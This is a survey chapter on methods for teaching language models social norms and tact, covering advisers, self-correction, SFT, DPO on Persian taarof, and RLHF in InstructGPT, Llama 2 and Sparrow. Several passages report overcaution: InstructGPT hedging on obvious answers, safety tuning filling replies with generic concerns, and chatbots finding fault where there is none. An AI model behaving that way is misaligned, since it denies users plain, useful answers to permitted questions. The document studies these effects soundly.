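The superego agent lets the user choose many of the norms a model follows, whereas a guard that reads a policy leaves that choice to the operator. Asking the user is especially useful for manners, because the user may know, for example, that the guest of honour stopped being vegan last year.

According to the paper's abstract, the system reduced harm scores by up to 98.3% and, when it used Claude Sonnet 4, refused 100% of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark. These figures come from the developers and concern dangerous requests, for which refusal is the right response. A system that refused everything would get the same refusal rate. The figures are therefore not evidence that the agent can apply a dietary rule sensibly or plan a considerate party.

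### Advice before the draft

Correcting a draft relies on the second model detecting what is missing. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the second model as an adviser before the reply is written. The adviser reads the user's message and states up to three norms that may apply. The answering model, whose weights don't change, then receives the message and the norms. In one example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the norms lead the answering model to add suggestions about culturally appropriate clothing.

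The adviser *G* reads the message *x* and states the relevant norms, *n* = *G*(*x*). The answering model *R* then writes the reply, *R*(*x*, *n*). Under its instructions, the adviser must give the scope of each norm, such as the country and occasion. It must not answer the question itself, judge the person, or guess anyone's religion or ethnicity from a name.

To train the adviser, Zhang and colleagues took 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions from existing collections, including NormAd. For 340 of the norms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one scene in which the person has yet to act, one in which the person follows the norm, and one in which the person breaks it. The adviser has to produce the same norm for all three. This should teach it not to treat what one guest does at a dinner as evidence of what the hosts expect. For the other 270 norms, Claude wrote only a scene in which the person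 breaks the norm, bringing the total to 1,290 examples. Many of the answers for those scenes also explain how the behaviour conflicts with the norm. None of the examples contains a reply to a user.

The main adviser is a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, and the main answering model is a 4-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning the adviser took 37 minutes on one GPU. The researchers tested the pair on 483 questions from SafeWorld and 1,885 from CultureBank, two question sets about situations where cultural norms matter. Each question comes with a reference norm or a description of local custom. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, listed every claim about norms in a reply and marked those that matched the reference.

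Coverage is the share of replies with at least one matching claim. Faithfulness is the share of a reply's claims that match, averaged across replies. A reply with four claims, one of which matches, counts fully towards coverage but scores 25% for faithfulness.

| Help given to the 4B answering model | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
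| None | 52.4% | 31.7% | 81.3% | 17.2% |
| Its own reasoning before the answer | 57.6% | 37.7% | 77.1% | 19.7% |
| SFT of the answering model | 58.8% | 39.1% | 78.7% | 34.9% |
| Untrained 4B adviser | 75.4% | 47.3% | 69.8% | 18.9% |
| Trained 4B adviser | 73.1% | 52.0% | 80.6% | 27.5% |
| Untrained 9B adviser | 72.7% | 43.4% | 67.7% | 18.6% |
| Untrained 9B adviser shown three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% | 74.9% | 23.7% |
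| Trained 9B adviser (NORMCRAFT) | 76.8% | 53.2% | 81.6% | 28.1% |

On SafeWorld, the trained adviser did far better than fine-tuning the 4B answering model on replies that Claude had written to the same training scenes. Fine-tuning scored higher on CultureBank faithfulness, 34.9% to 28.1%. On 2,315 multiple-choice questions about social studies, the answering model got 97.7% right with the adviser, 94.0% with no help, and 83.5% after fine-tuning. Most of the drop after fine-tuning came from answers in the wrong format, because the fine-tuning examples contained only open-ended replies. The adviser avoids such damage because it does not change the answering model.

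When the researchers looked up the three training norms most similar to each question and gave them to the answering model, its SafeWorld coverage was slightly lower than with no help. The adviser seems to help by working out which norm is relevant, which a search for similar text does badly.

The same adviser also improved coverage and faithfulness on SafeWorld for all fourteen answering models the researchers tried, from five model families. The gain in coverage shrank from 36.4 points for the smallest Qwen model to 13.5 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The largest commercial models may gain even less, since they probably know more of the norms and apply them more often without being told.

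### How much the training adds

The adviser is more than twice the size of the model it advises, so the comparison with fine-tuning is between 13 billion parameters and 4 billion. But the 4B adviser reached 75.4% coverage on SafeWorld with no special training, so size can't explain most of the advantage, and most of the gain came from adding a separate step for stating norms.

Training did little for coverage on SafeWorld, raising it by 4.1 points for the 9B adviser but lowering it by 2.3 points at 4B and 2.4 at 27B. It did improve precision, as faithfulness rose by 2.9 to 9.8 points across all five sizes tested. On CultureBank, training improved both measures at every size. The smallest adviser improved most, with coverage rising from 27.6% to 76.9%. However, CultureBank replies scored zero whenever the adviser's output was unusable, while on SafeWorld the system fell back to answering without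 advice. Some of the improvement on CultureBank may therefore come from the adviser learning to format its output correctly.

The human evaluation is also less favourable to training. Two annotators scored replies to 50 SafeWorld scenarios without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Coverage, by people | Faithfulness, by people |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| SFT of the answering model | 55.0% | 36.5% |
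| Untrained 9B adviser shown three examples | 75.0% | 47.6% |
| Trained 9B adviser | 73.0% | 45.8% |

The adviser given only three examples did slightly better than the trained one. With only 50 scenarios, the 95% interval for the difference in coverage runs from 14 points in favour of the three-example adviser to 10 points in favour of the trained one. These scenarios may also have put the trained adviser at a disadvantage, because the automatic judge preferred the three-example adviser on them too, but not on the full set. The advantage over fine-tuning is better established for coverage, at 18 points with an interval from 7 to 30, than for faithfulness, where the interval includes zero.

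The adviser's instructions also reveal that something is wrong in 291 of the 483 SafeWorld questions, because they ask which norm the described conduct violates. An adviser attached to a public chatbot would mostly process messages in which nobody has broken a norm. It would need to recognize when no advice is needed, and these tests barely measure that skill. Most of its warnings could be unnecessary, as with a classifier for rare violations.

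The larger problem for manners is that both measures score the norms in a reply, not its tact. A reply that lectures a tourist about modest dress gets full credit for coverage if the reference mentions modest dress, even if the tourist asked only about sunburn. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with a reference, not benefit to the user, and that such advice can present a common practice as an obligation or stereotype a country. They recommend letting users contest a norm or decline advice based on it. Since the norms are written in plain language, an application could show them to the user.

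An adviser cannot control the reply after giving its advice. A wrong norm can mislead the answering model, and a correct one may lead to a clumsy sentence that nobody checks. A developer could combine an adviser with a corrector, but would then have to run three models for each message. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the delay that the adviser alone adds.

### Models that correct themselves

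The adviser may not need to be a different model from the one that answers. The untrained 4B adviser and the 4B answering model it helped were the same release of Qwen3.5 in different roles. Letting the model reason freely before answering raised SafeWorld coverage from 52.4% to 57.6%, while having it first state the relevant norms raised coverage to 75.4%. Part of that difference may come from the hint in the adviser's instructions, but the model could evidently state many norms that it left out when it simply answered. On CultureBank, stating the norms first lowered coverage from 81.3% to 69.8%, so self-advice isn't reliable.

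Ji and colleagues tested two ways for a model to correct its own draft reply. In one, the model revised the reply using instructions from Constitutional AI, a method that normally uses such revisions as training data. In the other, it criticised the reply and then improved it. The table shows the scores for helpfulness and then harmlessness, each compared with the uncorrected model.

| Answering model | Constitutional AI instructions | Self-critique | Aligner 7B |
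|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.0%, +9.7% | +26.6%, +15.3% | +17.5%, +26.9% |
| Alpaca2 7B | +20.0%, +24.1% | +30.1%, +14.4% | +36.6%, +58.9% |
| Beaver 7B | +5.0%, +7.7% | +12.8%, −11.6% | +15.4%, +9.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | −0.5%, +27.4% | +15.0%, +11.1% | +17.8%, +19.5% |

Self-correction improved 14 of the 16 scores without any training. Aligner usually did better, but GPT-4, by far the strongest model in the table, gained more helpfulness from self-correction than from the small model's corrections. A capable model may correct its own replies better than a weaker model trained for the task can. Four models are too few to establish this, and all of them are old. The scores also don't measure tact separately, so a model that became safer by adding warnings could also have become preachier.

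In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024), Guangliang Liu and co-authors investigated why telling a model to correct itself works. They found that the instruction helps most when the right answer already ranks near the top of the model's options. They propose that the effect is superficial, because the instruction gives the model a shortcut to a better output without removing the immorality they detected in its internal activations.

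That finding fits the view that a base model has already learned both tactful and rude behaviour and mainly needs steering between them. A superficial correction from an outside layer can be enough, provided the instruction runs every time. It will help less with a norm the model has barely learned, and it can't supply missing context, so a model told to be more tactful may well offer condolences to a clerk whose job is to close dead customers' accounts.

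## Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good conduct

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example replies before it is used. Afterwards the model runs alone at its usual speed, whereas advisers and correctors have to run on every message.

### What the loss teaches

Let *x* be the user's message and *y* the example reply, with words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. SFT lowers

−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁),

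where the sum runs over the words of the reply only. This is the pretraining loss with the user's message masked, which means that the model reads the message but pays no penalty for predicting it badly. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to write users' messages, which is wasteful at best and harmful if the messages are offensive.

For the bereaved user's question, the training example is the tactful reply, which begins with "I'm". Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model would open with "Call" 40% of the time, "Please" 10% of the time (as in "Please accept my condolences"), and "I'm" 5% of the time. The first word adds −log 0.05, or 3.00, to the loss. A training step raises the logit of "I'm" in proportion to 1 − 0.05 and lowers the logit of every other word in proportion to its own probability. One large step might raise "I'm" from 5% to 14%, lower "Call" from 40%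 to 29%, and leave "Please" slightly below 10%. Enough repetition would raise "I'm" until both "Call" and "Please" were unlikely.

Training lowers the probability of the curt opening "Call" the most because the model used it the most, not because it is curt. It also lowers the probability of "Please", which could have begun an equally tactful reply. SFT treats the example reply as right and all others as wrong, whether they are rude or merely different.

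A training example in which the model opens with condolences doesn't show which feature of the user's message called for them. The model would probably offer the same sympathy to a clerk who closes dead customers' accounts for a living, unless the developers had added an example in which a clerk asks and gets a brisk answer. To teach the limits of a norm, developers have to write examples where it applies and examples where it doesn't.

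### Adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Several of the experiments below used a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones beside them. A language model does most of its work by multiplying activations by large grids of weights, called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix *W* with

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. In effect, the adapter boils each activation down to 16 numbers and computes its correction from those.

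An adapter is the most literal kind of added layer. It counts as an inside layer because the model computes every word with altered weights. But as with an outside layer, developers can store it in a small file, swap it for another, or remove it and get the original model back exactly.

### Eighty answers for GPT-3

PALMS is the best-known early attempt to teach values by supervised fine-tuning. It grew out of work for a customer who wanted GPT-3 to behave respectfully, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). Solaiman and Dennison give the fullest account in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*.

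The researchers listed sensitive topics and chose eight categories to work on. Bereavement was on the list but was not chosen. For each category they wrote a position. On human characteristics, for instance, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten were on subjects that GPT-3 had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer supplied answers of 40 to 340 words. An earlier batch by one of the researchers had been weak, and the model trained on it produced answers that were just as weak. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the new answers, tested it, added examples where it did poorly, and repeated the process once.

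The finished dataset was about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth the size of GPT-3's training data. Solaiman and Dennison gave the questions a tenth of the weight of the answers in the loss, rather than masking them completely.

The test used 40 new questions, five per category, and each model answered every question three times. Three people who didn't know which model had written each answer rated it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position. The table gives the average ratings for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters.

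| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Only six of the 40 test questions resembled one in the training set, so the model had not simply memorised answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect it drew on similar text from pretraining.

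The researchers fine-tuned eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters upwards, and the ratings improved most in the largest. Its average toxicity score from the Perspective API went from the highest of the eight before fine-tuning to the lowest afterwards. The researchers infer that bigger models should need fewer examples for the same change in behaviour.

To check whether good writing alone was responsible, they trained control models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. The control models' toxicity scores fell between those of the other two. But the passages weren't answers to questions, and GPT-3 was a base model that had not been trained as an assistant. In early trials, the largest model needed about 60 examples to learn the punctuation, the length and the habit of answering the question. Some of the gain in the table may therefore come from learning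 to answer questions, which the control passages did not teach.

The method also barely addresses tact. The writer's guidelines banned the first person, contractions and feelings, which ruled out sentences like "I'm sorry about your father." An answer can also be rated well for its position even if its manner is awful. In one test question, a child describes sexual abuse by a teacher. The fine-tuned model recognised the abuse and suggested people to tell, but it also told the child to be "very grateful" for the chance to choose. Solaiman and Dennison call that remark actively harmful. They chose this answer as an example because its rating was close to the category's average.

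Developers who want to teach a norm now usually start from a model that already follows instructions and is seldom abusive, so the faults left to correct are subtler than GPT-3's were in 2021. They can also put the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Solaiman and Dennison raised this option but could not test it with all 80 answers, which were too long for GPT-3 to take in at once. Current models can easily take in the full 120 kilobytes, and the work on Persian manners described below includes a small comparison of prompting and fine-tuning.

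### Answering people who say something wrong

Good manners are hardest when the other person behaves badly, and early chatbots tended to agree with whatever users said. When a user mentioned seeing someone overdose and telling nobody, GPT-3 and BlenderBot gave replies that condoned it. *PROSOCIALDIALOG* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) was designed to teach chatbots a better response than agreeing or changing the subject with a canned line.

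Researchers built a dataset of 58,137 conversations in which one speaker says something problematic and the other objects constructively. To spare people from writing offensive lines, they had GPT-3 play the first speaker, starting from situations in *Social Chemistry 101* and two similar collections. Crowd workers played the second. Before replying, a worker chose or wrote a rule of thumb, such as "You should look out for others." The researchers drew on studies of how people take criticism, and told workers to ask a question before objecting, show empathy, and suggest something better to do. Other workers labelled how much caution each remark called for.

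Kim and colleagues trained a chatbot called Prost on the data and six datasets of ordinary conversation. One version replied directly, while another wrote a rule of thumb before replying. On 400 test conversations, judges preferred the rule-first version overall in 29.6% of comparisons and the direct version in 21.9%, with ties in nearly all the rest. They also preferred the rule-first version to GPT-3, by 75.2% to 10.7%, and to the instruction-trained GPT-3, by 59.1% to 20.2%. Prost had a large advantage over the GPT-3 models because it had trained on conversations of exactly this kind and they had not.

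Real comments from Reddit were a fairer test. When replying to offensive ones, the rule-first version disagreed 38.7% of the time and the direct version 14.8%, while the instruction-trained GPT-3 stayed neutral in 90% of cases. However, a classifier of offensive language flagged 19.3% of the rule-first version's replies and 6.0% of the direct version's. Kim and colleagues think many of these flags were mistakes, since a reply that rejects an insult often has to repeat it.

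They also trained a separate model, Canary, to write the rules of thumb, so that developers could update the norms without retraining the chatbot. When GPT-3 received Canary's rules in its prompt, judges rated it about as highly overall as the instruction-trained version. Canary resembles the later NORMCRAFT adviser.

The judges found Prost at least as respectful as the models it was compared with, but they were reading other people's conversations. Nobody asked the people Prost was correcting, who may feel that a chatbot quoting rules at them is rude or preachy.

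### Trouble in ordinary conversation

A model fine-tuned on conversations about robbing shops and insulting minorities may respond poorly to someone who has had a bad day. In *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, Das and Srihari (2024) fine-tuned four models on ProsocialDialog and then on a set of everyday conversations about feelings. A classifier still flagged a considerable share of their replies to casual remarks. Some replies missed a problem the user had mentioned only in passing. Others found fault where there was none, apparently because the model had learned to respond as though users had done something wrong.

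In one example, a user said that a driver in the next lane opened the door and threw up. A small model with ordinary fine-tuning replied that the user should be "so mad at them". A model trained to write rules of thumb had the same problem and advised that it is wrong to throw up in a car.

Das and Srihari tried to fix this by showing the model bad replies as well as good ones. They trained a second model to write antisocial replies, mixed these with other candidates, and ranked them all by their likeness to the reference reply and by a classifier's estimate of how socially acceptable they were. For each pair of candidates, training then added the penalty

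max(0, *m* + *s*(worse) − *s*(better)),

where *s* measures how closely the model's internal representation of a reply matches that of the conversation, and *m* is a margin. The penalty disappears once the better reply matches more closely by at least *m*. This is called contrastive learning, because the model learns from the difference between two replies. It ran alongside the usual SFT loss.

On the everyday conversations, the classifier flagged 34.9% of replies from the small model with ordinary fine-tuning, counting all four of its levels of concern. It flagged 13.7% of replies from the contrastive version. When Das and Srihari left out the specially written bad replies but kept the rest of the method, the figure rose to 22.5%, the largest increase from removing any one part. The full version responded to the driver story by saying it was sorry to hear it and asking what the user had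 done.

The numbers are less reliable than they look. The classifier used for scoring also helped rank the training candidates and choose the final replies, so the method was partly optimized for that classifier's scores, and the classifier agreed only moderately with human labels. In the audit, the models also saw only one previous remark, which makes any conversation harder to follow. Human judges did prefer the contrastive model to Prost, by 30.0% to 23.2% with many ties, even though it was about a tenth of the size. But they preferred GPT-4 to the contrastive model by 45.9% to 24.3%, so by 2024 a good general-purpose chatbot with none of this special training already outperformed a small model trained for the task.

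### Teaching a model to refuse the first cup of tea

All of this work is at least as much about right and wrong as about manners. The best evidence on manners in the narrow sense comes from *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. The ritual also has limits. A chief executive who turned down a special tea that an employee had brought for everyone would seem disrespectful.

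Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 role-play scenarios, 70% of which call for taarof. Each comes with a description of the expected behaviour, drawn from academic and cultural sources and checked by native speakers. GPT-4 judged whether a reply met the description, and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50.

Of five models from 2024, none got more than 42% right when the scenario called for taarof, a Persian custom of politeness, though all got at least 76% right when it didn't. The replies were seldom rude. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Llama 3 8B, the best of the five on taarof, as polite, but only 41.7% met the Persian expectation. Larger models were more capable of taarof than their scores in English indicated. Without any additional training, writing the scenarios in Persian instead of English raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6% and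 GPT-4o's by 33 points.

The researchers then tried three ways of teaching taarof to Llama 3 8B: putting 12 examples in the prompt, SFT, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. They set aside 105 scenarios for testing. DPO lowers −log σ(β(*g*⁺ − *g*⁻)), where *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are the amounts by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred and the rejected reply, β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

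At the start of training, *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are both zero, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of "No, please let me pay" by 5 and lowers that of "How kind, thank you" by 5, the loss falls to 0.31. SFT would have used only the first reply.

The table gives the results, along with the scores of 33 people who each answered 30 of the scenarios.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
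|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | – |
| After SFT | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| After DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

SFT scored only slightly higher than the prompt. The percentages imply that 78 test scenarios called for taarof, so SFT's lead on those was one scenario, well within the judge's margin of error. An operator with a dozen good examples could start by pasting them into the prompt.

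DPO did far better, probably in part because it also trained on bad replies, but the two runs differed in other ways. SFT went through its data ten times and DPO three, with different software and settings. After SFT, the model got 93.5% of the taarof scenarios in its training set right but only 59.0% of the new ones, so it had largely memorised the training set. A shorter run might have done better. After DPO, the model scored 68.4% on the scenarios it had trained on and 79.5% on new ones. Models rarely do better on unfamiliar material, so the near-native score on the new scenarios probably overstates the model's ability.

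The results on boundaries are encouraging. Both methods improved performance on the scenarios in the right-hand column, which a model that had learned only to refuse everything would have failed. There are only 27 of these scenarios, however, and the gains amount to four for SFT and two for DPO. The training set included many occasions when taarof is out of place, which is the kind of counterexample needed in the case of the bereavement clerk.

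Some of the responses that passed seem more recited than tactful. In one scenario, a friend at a cinema offers to pay for the popcorn. After DPO, the model insisted on paying because the friend was "a guest in our home". GPT-4 passed the response because the expected behaviour was to insist, even though the two were at a cinema. The failures included a child who accepted strawberries at the first offer and an employee, allergic to seafood, who told the boss he would pick a different kind of sushi restaurant. According to the annotation, the employee should have kept quiet about the allergy at first, so teaching a norm faithfully can mean teaching something that a careful developer would rather leave out.

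The training data may also have taught the model other habits. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that models often justified a correct reply with a stereotype, such as that men should pay, even when the custom applied equally to women. Acceptable replies from these same models went into the training set. Every scenario also ends after one reply, while real taarof goes back and forth until somebody gives in, so a model that never gives in would pass this test but be exhausting to talk to.

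### Side effects of a narrow diet

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can damage unrelated abilities. After PALMS, the largest GPT-3 did slightly worse on 12 of 18 general tests and slightly better on six. Its biggest loss was about two points, on adding six-digit numbers. The fine-tuned baseline in the NORMCRAFT experiment lost over ten points on multiple-choice questions.

The training setup probably explains a good part of the difference. Seventy of the 80 PALMS examples were on general subjects, and Solaiman and Dennison trained on the set for only two passes, at a thirtieth of the usual learning rate. NORMCRAFT's baseline didn't mix in general examples. Kim and colleagues also mixed ordinary conversation into Prost's training, warning that a model trained on ProsocialDialog alone could become a "negativity-prone chatbot".

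A model can apply manners too widely in the same way. Gohari Sadr and colleagues did not report how their trained models behaved outside Iran. They tested versions of the scenarios that named no country, but reported those results only for the models before training. Nobody knows, then, whether the Llama model that learned to turn down tea in Tehran would also turn it down in Hamburg, where the host might take the refusal literally.

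## Rewards from human ratings and from written rules

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write the reply the model should imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people only choose between replies a model has already written, which is easier for matters of tone. Many people who would struggle to write a condolence note can tell which of two is kinder. Their choices also show the model what they dislike, as the rejected replies did when a Llama model learned taarof through DPO.

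### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had some SFT. Once people have compared its replies to a message *x*, developers train the reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number *r*(*x*, *y*) for a reply *y*. They treat the difference between two such numbers as a forecast of the person's choice:

*P*(*y*⁺ preferred to *y*⁻) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)),

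where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If *y*⁺ is the reply the person chose, training lowers the average of

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)).

If the reward model gives the tactful reply to the bereaved user a score of 1.5 and the curt one 0.5, it predicts a 73% chance that a person would choose the tactful reply. The loss is 0.31 if the person does choose it and 1.31 if they choose the curt one. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability or the losses, so the scores show how the two replies compare but not whether either is polite enough.

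For the next stage, let π be the language model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before this stage. Training raises the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)).

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training has made a reply 20 times as likely as it was, the logarithm of that ratio is 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the reply loses 0.3 points. The training usually uses an algorithm called PPO. The model writes replies to many messages, and PPO makes those that scored better than expected more likely and the rest less likely.

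If training could reach the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, each reply's new probability would be proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β). Suppose the model could give the bereaved user only three replies.

| Reply | Score | Probability before | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 1.0 | 60% | 23% | 0.01% |
| Preachy | 1.5 | 20% | 21% | 0.7% |
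| Tactful | 2.0 | 20% | 56% | 99% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost always writes the reply with the highest score, which works well if the scores are right. But suppose the reward model overrates sympathetic words and gives the preachy reply a score of 2.2. The model would then write the preachy reply 88% of the time with β at 0.1, and about half the time with β at 0.5. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it is still true that the harder developers push for a high score, the more the model's conduct depends on the reward model's mistakes.

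### Prompting, fine-tuning and feedback in InstructGPT

The best-known early comparison of these methods is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI researchers hired about 40 contractors, partly for how well they recognised and responded to sensitive requests. The contractors wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and ranked replies to about 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained GPT-3 against it and called the result InstructGPT.

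To make the comparison with prompted GPT-3 fair, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best examples to put before a user's request, and the team used those that the reward model scored highest. Contractors ranked plain GPT-3 worst, followed by prompted GPT-3, the SFT model and the RLHF model, InstructGPT. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, to prompted GPT-3 in 71%, and to the SFT model in about 73%. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. All this extra training took less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining.

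The contractors also found InstructGPT's replies more suitable for a customer assistant. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. During training, the contractors had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, so the model learned to do what people asked, whether or not it was polite. The SFT model was the least toxic, but people liked its continuations least, perhaps because they were very short or broken.

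InstructGPT also tended to hedge when the answer was obvious. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict this and listed the factors involved, though the pumpkin would explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, which taught the reward model to score hedging highly. Similarly, if raters were told to reward empathy, a model could learn to offer condolences where none are called for.

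The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models did nearly as well, predicting 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose ratings they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other contractors. This is good evidence that the method doesn't just memorise a few people's tastes, though both groups came from the same two hiring services. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and most comparisons were judged by only one person each. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that these were the right people to ask. OpenAI also wrote the rating instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, which fits Leibo and colleagues' view of RLHF as product design.

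### Llama 2 and a test of social norms

Meta used far more ratings for Llama 2 Chat, released in 2023. It began with 27,540 written examples for SFT, then collected more than a million comparisons. For safety, annotators first wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad reply, along with the safe reply the model should give. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched to comparisons because the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

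Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since a reply can be good in one respect and bad in the other. During RLHF, it used the safety score for risky kinds of prompts or when that score was very low, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It also asked annotators how much better the preferred reply was, and trained the reward models to leave a wider gap between the two replies' scores when annotators reported a large difference.

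These ratings also showed how well a reward model detects small differences. The helpfulness model matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of pairs in which one reply was significantly better. When the difference was negligible or the annotators were unsure, it matched them only 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference between a tactful reply and an adequate one is often small. Over thousands of comparisons, random errors largely cancel, but a consistent bias, such as favoring longer replies, would not.

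In another stage of Meta's safety training, the developers put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky message, collected the model's reply, and then fine-tuned the model to give that reply without the sentence. This helped most when the original reply was poor, but it often made good replies vaguer and filled them with generic concerns. Meta therefore kept only the new replies that its safety reward model scored higher than the originals.

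In *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 to argue that RLHF improves a model's understanding of norms. Their test has 12,383 multiple-choice questions from an American education website, covering 402 skills in social studies and language arts. The 70-billion-parameter chat model averaged 84.2%, 38.6% above the base model. They seem to mean percentage points, as they do elsewhere when comparing scores, which would put the base model at about 46%, not far above the 38.4% expected from guessing.

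Yuan and colleagues wrongly call RLHF the "only notable difference" between the two models. The chat model had also been through SFT, and some of its advantage probably comes from having learned to answer questions at all. Both models took the test without examples of the format, which puts a base model at a disadvantage. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of everything Meta did after pretraining.

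The questions also have little to do with manners, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still be unpleasant to talk to. In one, the model has to pick which of four sentences is an example of a law, and the correct answer is about stopping at a red light. In another, it has to pick the sentence that states a fact, and the correct answer is that spinach is native to Asia.

### A classifier as the judge

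Peng and colleagues took their reward from a norm classifier instead of people's comparisons. The classifier was trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which one boy always behaves badly and the other always behaves well, so each panel is already labeled.

They had GPT-2 write a sentence to follow each sentence from a collection of stories, and the classifier marked the result as acceptable or not. The loss for a whole sentence was

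*L* × (1 + ρβ(1 − *C*)),

where *L* is the average loss per word, *C* is 1 for an acceptable sentence and 0 for a violation, and ρ sets the strength of the punishment. Here β is a factor that starts near 1 and shrinks by 0.05 each round, unlike the β in RLHF. If ρβ is 2, a violation gets three times the loss of an acceptable sentence with the same *L*. The researchers kept *L* in the formula to stop the text from breaking down into fragments.

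People then labelled sentences from GPT-2 before and after this training.

| Stories | Norm-breaking before | Norm-breaking after | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday events | 58.5% | 22.6% | 61% |
| Plots of popular fiction | 72.9% | 53.1% | 27% |
| Science fiction | 26.6% | 18.3% | 31% |

The text stayed about as fluent as before. But the first two rows rest on about 50 sentences per model, and the difference in the second is only just distinguishable from chance. The classifier trained on the comic did not work well on everyday stories, so Peng and colleagues collected new labels for those. It reflects the norms of mainstream American culture, and it judges one sentence at a time, so it can miss a remark that is rude only because of what came before.

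The experiment concerned what characters do in stories, and a model whose characters behave better is not necessarily more courteous to its user. But it showed that a classifier could replace a human judge during training. Peng and colleagues also found a reason not to use sentiment as a substitute for norms, since a sentiment score conflicted with their norm classifier on 46.9% of 600 sentences.

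### One rule at a time

When a rater picks the better of two replies, the choice doesn't record what was wrong with the other one. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, addressed this by asking raters about specific rules. At DeepMind, they built Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and can cite evidence from the web. It had 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". In each test conversation, a person saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then said whether it had.

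The researchers fitted one reward model to these judgements and others to ordinary preferences, then trained Sparrow on both kinds of score. People preferred it to versions that relied on prompting or SFT, and it broke the rule in 8% of conversations where someone was trying to make it do so. Because each judgement names a rule, developers can see which rules the model breaks and collect more data on them.

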